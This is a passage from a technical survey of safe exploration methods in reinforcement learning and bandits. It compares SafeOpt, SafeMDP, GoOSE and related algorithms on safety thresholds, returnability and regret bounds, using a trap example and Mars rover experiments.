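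Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, define safety in a similar way for runs with no fixed end. They call a set of state-action pairs closed if, after any action in the set, the agent can always take an action from the set next, whatever state it reaches. A closed set is safe if none of its actions is dangerous in itself. In the trap, action a in state 1 is a safe set on its own. Adding b would make the set unsafe, because it would then also need an action in state 2, and every action there is below the threshold. The paper gives the example of a tightrope walker who has just lost their balance and will fall whatever they do next, though they haven't fallen yet.

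### A whole policy as one arm

The bandit model can also rule out b if each arm is a whole policy and its yield is the lowest reward in a run. Suppose there are two actions in each state, which makes four policies. The two that choose a in state 1 have a lowest reward of 0.6, and the two that choose b have a lowest reward of 0. With h = 0.5, the unsafe set consists of the two policies that choose b. (A threshold on the average reward would be weaker. A policy that earns 0.9 in nine steps and 0 in the tenth still averages 0.81.)

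Berkenkamp and colleagues' drone tuning works much like this, since each controller setting is a policy and the learner evaluates it over a whole flight. This is practical because the controller has only a few parameters. An MDP with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| policies that choose a fixed action in each state, so 100 states and four actions give about 10⁶⁰ arms. A learner could handle that many only if similar policies had similar lowest rewards, but changing a single action can send the agent into a trap.

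The learner also needs a reset after each trial, because the next policy has to start from the same state. If the learner wrongly certifies a policy that chooses b, and nobody can move the agent out of state 2, the error also invalidates every later trial.

A learner that sees only the result of each finished run also cannot intervene during a run. *GoSafe* (2021) searches over policies too, but it learns in which states its backup controller can still prevent a failure.

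### Carrying the threshold over to states

SafeOpt certifies arms as safe, and SafeMDP extends this method to states. Each state s has an unknown safety value g(s), which must be at least h in every state the agent visits. The agent starts in a seed set of safe states, knows where each action leads, and can take noisy measurements of g(s) in its current state. Like SafeOpt, SafeMDP relies on a Gaussian process and a Lipschitz constant L.

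If the agent knows the safety values in a set S to within ε, it can add a new state s only if s meets three conditions:

- *Safety*: g(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some state s′ in S.
- *Reachability*: some action leads from a state in S to s.
- *Returnability*: the agent can get from s back to S through states that meet the safety condition.

A bandit learner needs only the safety condition. Reachability excludes safe states that the learner cannot get to, such as one on the far side of a ravine, and returnability excludes states it cannot get back from, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's method.

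Returnability is stricter than the backward rule of Zuo and colleagues. Suppose every action in state 2 yielded 0.7 instead of 0. The backward rule would then allow b, and the agent could get 0.9 once and 0.7 in every later step, which is more than the 0.6 it gets from a. SafeMDP would still exclude state 2 because the agent could not get back. Roderick and colleagues call such states "safe islands" and exclude them because an agent could get stuck on one and perform worse than necessary forever. Excluding them makes sense while the agent is still learning, since an unexplored island could just as well yield 0.51.

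Like SafeOpt, SafeMDP enlarges the safe set by measuring expanders. It picks the most uncertain one and travels there by the shortest safe path. Such a path always exists because the agent can travel between any two states in its certified set. But the agent may have to travel far to take a single measurement, which a bandit learner never has to do.

The method also works when the threshold applies to actions. Turchetta and colleagues insert an extra state for each action. For example, choosing b in state 1 takes the agent to a new state "1b", whose only exit leads to state 2. A limit on action b in state 1 then becomes a limit on state 1b, and the algorithm needs no other change. Whether the threshold applies to actions or states is therefore largely a matter of notation. The agent's inability to return from state 2 is a real difference, because relabelling cannot remove it.

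The theorem is almost the same as SafeOpt's, except that the agent eventually certifies every state it could safely reach and leave, up to the accuracy ε, instead of finding a good arm. The formula for the number of measurements differs only in not adding 1 to the number of reachable states. The theorem also uses the same very wide intervals, so Turchetta and colleagues used much narrower ones in their experiment.

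That experiment simulated a rover on a map of Mars, 120 metres by 70, divided into squares of one metre. The real rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. They set the limit at 25 degrees, a rise of about 47 centimetres per metre. Because the limit applies only to climbing, the rover may always step down into a crater, even if no permitted step leads out again. The crater is therefore a realistic version of the trap. These were the results over 525 measurements, or until the first unsafe move:

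| Method | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| SafeMDP | Safely explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach |
| No returnability condition | Obeyed the slope limit but soon got stuck |
| No slope limit | Crossed the edge of the crater and eventually tried an unsafe move |
| No preference for measurements that expand the safe set | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| Random moves | Tried an unsafe move after some exploration |

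The experiment supports using both conditions, since dropping either one led to failure. But it covered only one piece of terrain, and Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good exploration.

The kind of uncertainty also depends on how the problem is described. In Moldovan and Abbeel's version, a rover may fail to climb a slope, so the result of its action is uncertain. In SafeMDP, the rover always reaches the intended square, and a slope that is too steep counts as a breach of the safety threshold. This turns uncertainty about transitions into uncertainty about heights, which a Gaussian process can model. It would not help with a rover that sometimes slides sideways into the wrong square.

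### One graph for both problems

A later paper, *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019), describes both bandits and MDPs with known transitions as graphs. Each arm or state is a point, and an arrow leads from x to x′ if the learner may choose x′ immediately after x. In a bandit, arrows connect every pair of points in both directions, so every arm is reachable and returnable, and only the safety condition remains. In an MDP, some of the arrows are missing. The trap has arrows from state 1 to itself and to state 2, but state 2 has an arrow only to itself. Adding an arrow from state 2 back to state 1 would limit the damage done by b to a single bad step.

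The GoOSE algorithm ("Goal Oriented Safe Exploration") adds safety to an existing algorithm that has none, such as GP-UCB. The existing algorithm suggests an arm or a state. If GoOSE has already certified the suggestion as safe, the learner follows it. Otherwise, GoOSE takes safe measurements that could help certify it, until it either succeeds or finds that it cannot. If it cannot, the existing algorithm suggests another. SafeOpt and SafeMDP instead explore the whole edge of the safe set, including parts irrelevant to the task.

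On bandit problems drawn at random from a Gaussian process, GoOSE found good arms faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. On MDPs, the task was to find a safe path to a goal. GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP on 800 artificial maps. On Mars, with 64 combinations of start and goal, Turchetta and colleagues also tested a 2018 method by Wachi and colleagues. These are the results as a percentage of SafeMDP's:

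| | GoOSE | The 2018 method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurements before finding the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the route travelled while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

SafeMDP cannot take a goal into account, so it was bound to waste some effort here. Of the other two methods, GoOSE takes fewer measurements. The 2018 method travels less, but it is not guaranteed to find a path even if one exists. For a rover, a short route may matter more than taking few measurements.

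All three methods use Gaussian processes. The computation needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as many measurements take about eight times as much computation. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements taken within a distance λ. A new measurement then changes only the estimates for nearby states, and the computation per update stays constant. However, the safety values of states up to λ apart can differ by as much as L·λ, so the margin of error can never shrink below L·λ. With L = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, it is always at least 0.1.

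Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, requires L but not a norm. It first explores the safe set and then looks for reward inside it. On Martian terrain, it found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, in far less time and without a safety violation. Like SafeMDP and GoOSE, it assumes that each action has one known result.

### When the agent does not know where actions lead

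*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) and several other methods allow transitions to be random. The agent then has to establish that an action will *never* lead to a trap, which a finite number of trials cannot show without further assumptions. For example, an action that leads to a trap 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not doing so in 100 trials.

Roderick and colleagues solve this with analogies. Their agent knows which actions are dangerous in themselves, but not where the others lead. It also knows which situations are similar. Before walking a tightrope between two tall buildings, for example, it can practise on one just above the ground. For each pair of situations, the agent has a number Δ that limits the total difference between their transition probabilities:

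Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P(matching state | s̃, ã)| ≤ Δ

The sum is over all possible next states s′, and s̃ and ã are the state and action in the practice situation. If Δ is zero, the agent can learn everything about the high rope from the low one. If Δ is 0.02, a step that never causes a fall on the low rope could still cause one up to 1% of the time on the high rope.

With high probability, the agent stays safe for the entire run, however long it is. Roderick and colleagues require this because a small risk at every step adds up over time. The guarantee requires the agent to start in a safe set where it can move around freely, and the bound on its learning time depends on the probability of the rarest possible transition.

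*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, by Shi, Liang and Shroff, explains why unsafe states are harder to handle than unsafe actions. If only actions can be unsafe, every state offers at least one safe action, and the agent can consider each step separately. If states can be unsafe too, an action that is safe now may leave the agent without a safe action later, so its choice at each step depends on what it knows about all the following steps. Even if it knows the immediate risk of the best action exactly, it may have to avoid that action because it is unsure about the states that follow.

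Like the rule of Zuo and colleagues, the paper's algorithm works backwards to find actions that cannot lead to an unsafe state. It also adds bonuses that encourage the agent to explore where uncertainty about other steps restricts it. The algorithm must start with a known safe policy and that policy's safety values, and it must know which states can follow each action, though not how likely they are. Shi and colleagues argue that every safe algorithm needs this knowledge of possible next states. If the agent wrongly believes that an action may lead to an unsafe state, it never tries the action, and it loses reward in every run if that action is the best one. If it wrongly believes that the action cannot lead there, it will eventually enter the unsafe state.

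For K runs of H steps, and a model in which d numbers describe each transition, the regret is of order

d·H³·√(dK) / Δ_c

ignoring logarithms, where Δ_c is a parameter that depends on the safety constraint. This matches the best earlier result for problems in which only actions can be unsafe, so unsafe states do not make the known bound worse. Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than the order of

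max{d·H·√K, H/Δ_c²}

which has the same form as Pacchiano and colleagues' lower bound for bandits. "Near-optimal" is generous, however. With d = 5, H = 10 and a million runs, the lower bound is 50,000 if Δ_c is 1. The upper bound is about 11 million, which is more than the 10 million that the agent could lose at most.

Zuo and colleagues need neither a known safe policy nor a list of possible next states, but they allow violations during learning. Over K runs with S states and A actions, the total excess over the limit is of order

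H·√(SAK) + S²AH²

ignoring logarithms. The second term is the same as in Xiong and colleagues' bound, so this guarantee is just as weak for short runs.

Safety constraints can also make it easier to learn about rewards. Suppose that action b leads to state 2 or back to state 1 at random. Removing b leaves only a, whose result is always the same, so the agent no longer has to average over many runs to find out what b is worth. If no safe policy's total reward is random, the regret on a given problem grows only with a power of log K instead of √K. However, the agent still has to find out which actions to remove, and that can take a long time if their costs are only slightly above the limit or if they rarely lead to a trap.

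*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* extends its yes-or-no signal of harm from bandits to MDPs. There, a single harmful event may not identify the mistake, because the harm can come several steps after the action that made it unavoidable. Suppose action b leads to state 2, where both available actions do harm. The agent has to try both before it can conclude that b was the mistake, because until then the untried action might still be safe. The paper's algorithm finds all such state-action pairs in a finite expected number of steps. In simulations, learning them first also seemed to help the agent learn a navigation task, much as the analysis by Zuo and colleagues would suggest.

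### What the bandit assumption leaves out

Sui and colleagues justified using a bandit model by comparing it with Moldovan and Abbeel's work on MDPs. They pointed out that in the more general MDP setting, safe policies do not always exist, the algorithms are far more complex, and convergence is not guaranteed.

SafeMDP partly addressed this a year later, with a convergence guarantee and a bound nearly identical to SafeOpt's. It is more complicated than SafeOpt because it has to check for ways back and plan routes, but it avoids the large optimisation problem that Moldovan and Abbeel solve at every step. Having states therefore does not by itself rule out strong guarantees. The case that it does is much stronger when transitions are unknown or random. The agent then needs analogies or a list of possible next states, or it has to accept some violations. SafeOpt avoids all of these because it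 never has to predict where a choice will lead.

SafeOpt avoids that problem by assuming that earlier choices don't affect later rounds, which may not be true. If a drug builds up in the body, a dose that is safe on the first day may not be safe on the tenth. Electrical stimulation for rehabilitation is meant to change the patient, so the same stimulation pattern may have a different effect a month later. SafeOpt's theorem does not rule out a series of acceptable choices that leaves the patient in a condition where no acceptable choice remains.

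Treating the state as a context does not solve this either. Suppose a contextual bandit learner chooses b in the first round of the trap and then sees the context "state 2" in every later round. Regret compares the learner with other policies in the contexts that actually came up. The learner has no regret, because b was the best choice in the first round and every policy earns 0 in state 2. Yet if it had always chosen a, it would have earned 0.6 in every round. Sun and colleagues measure EXP4.R's regret the same way. They also assume that some mixture of experts is safe in every round, which fails once a robot has moved into a place where every action is too risky.
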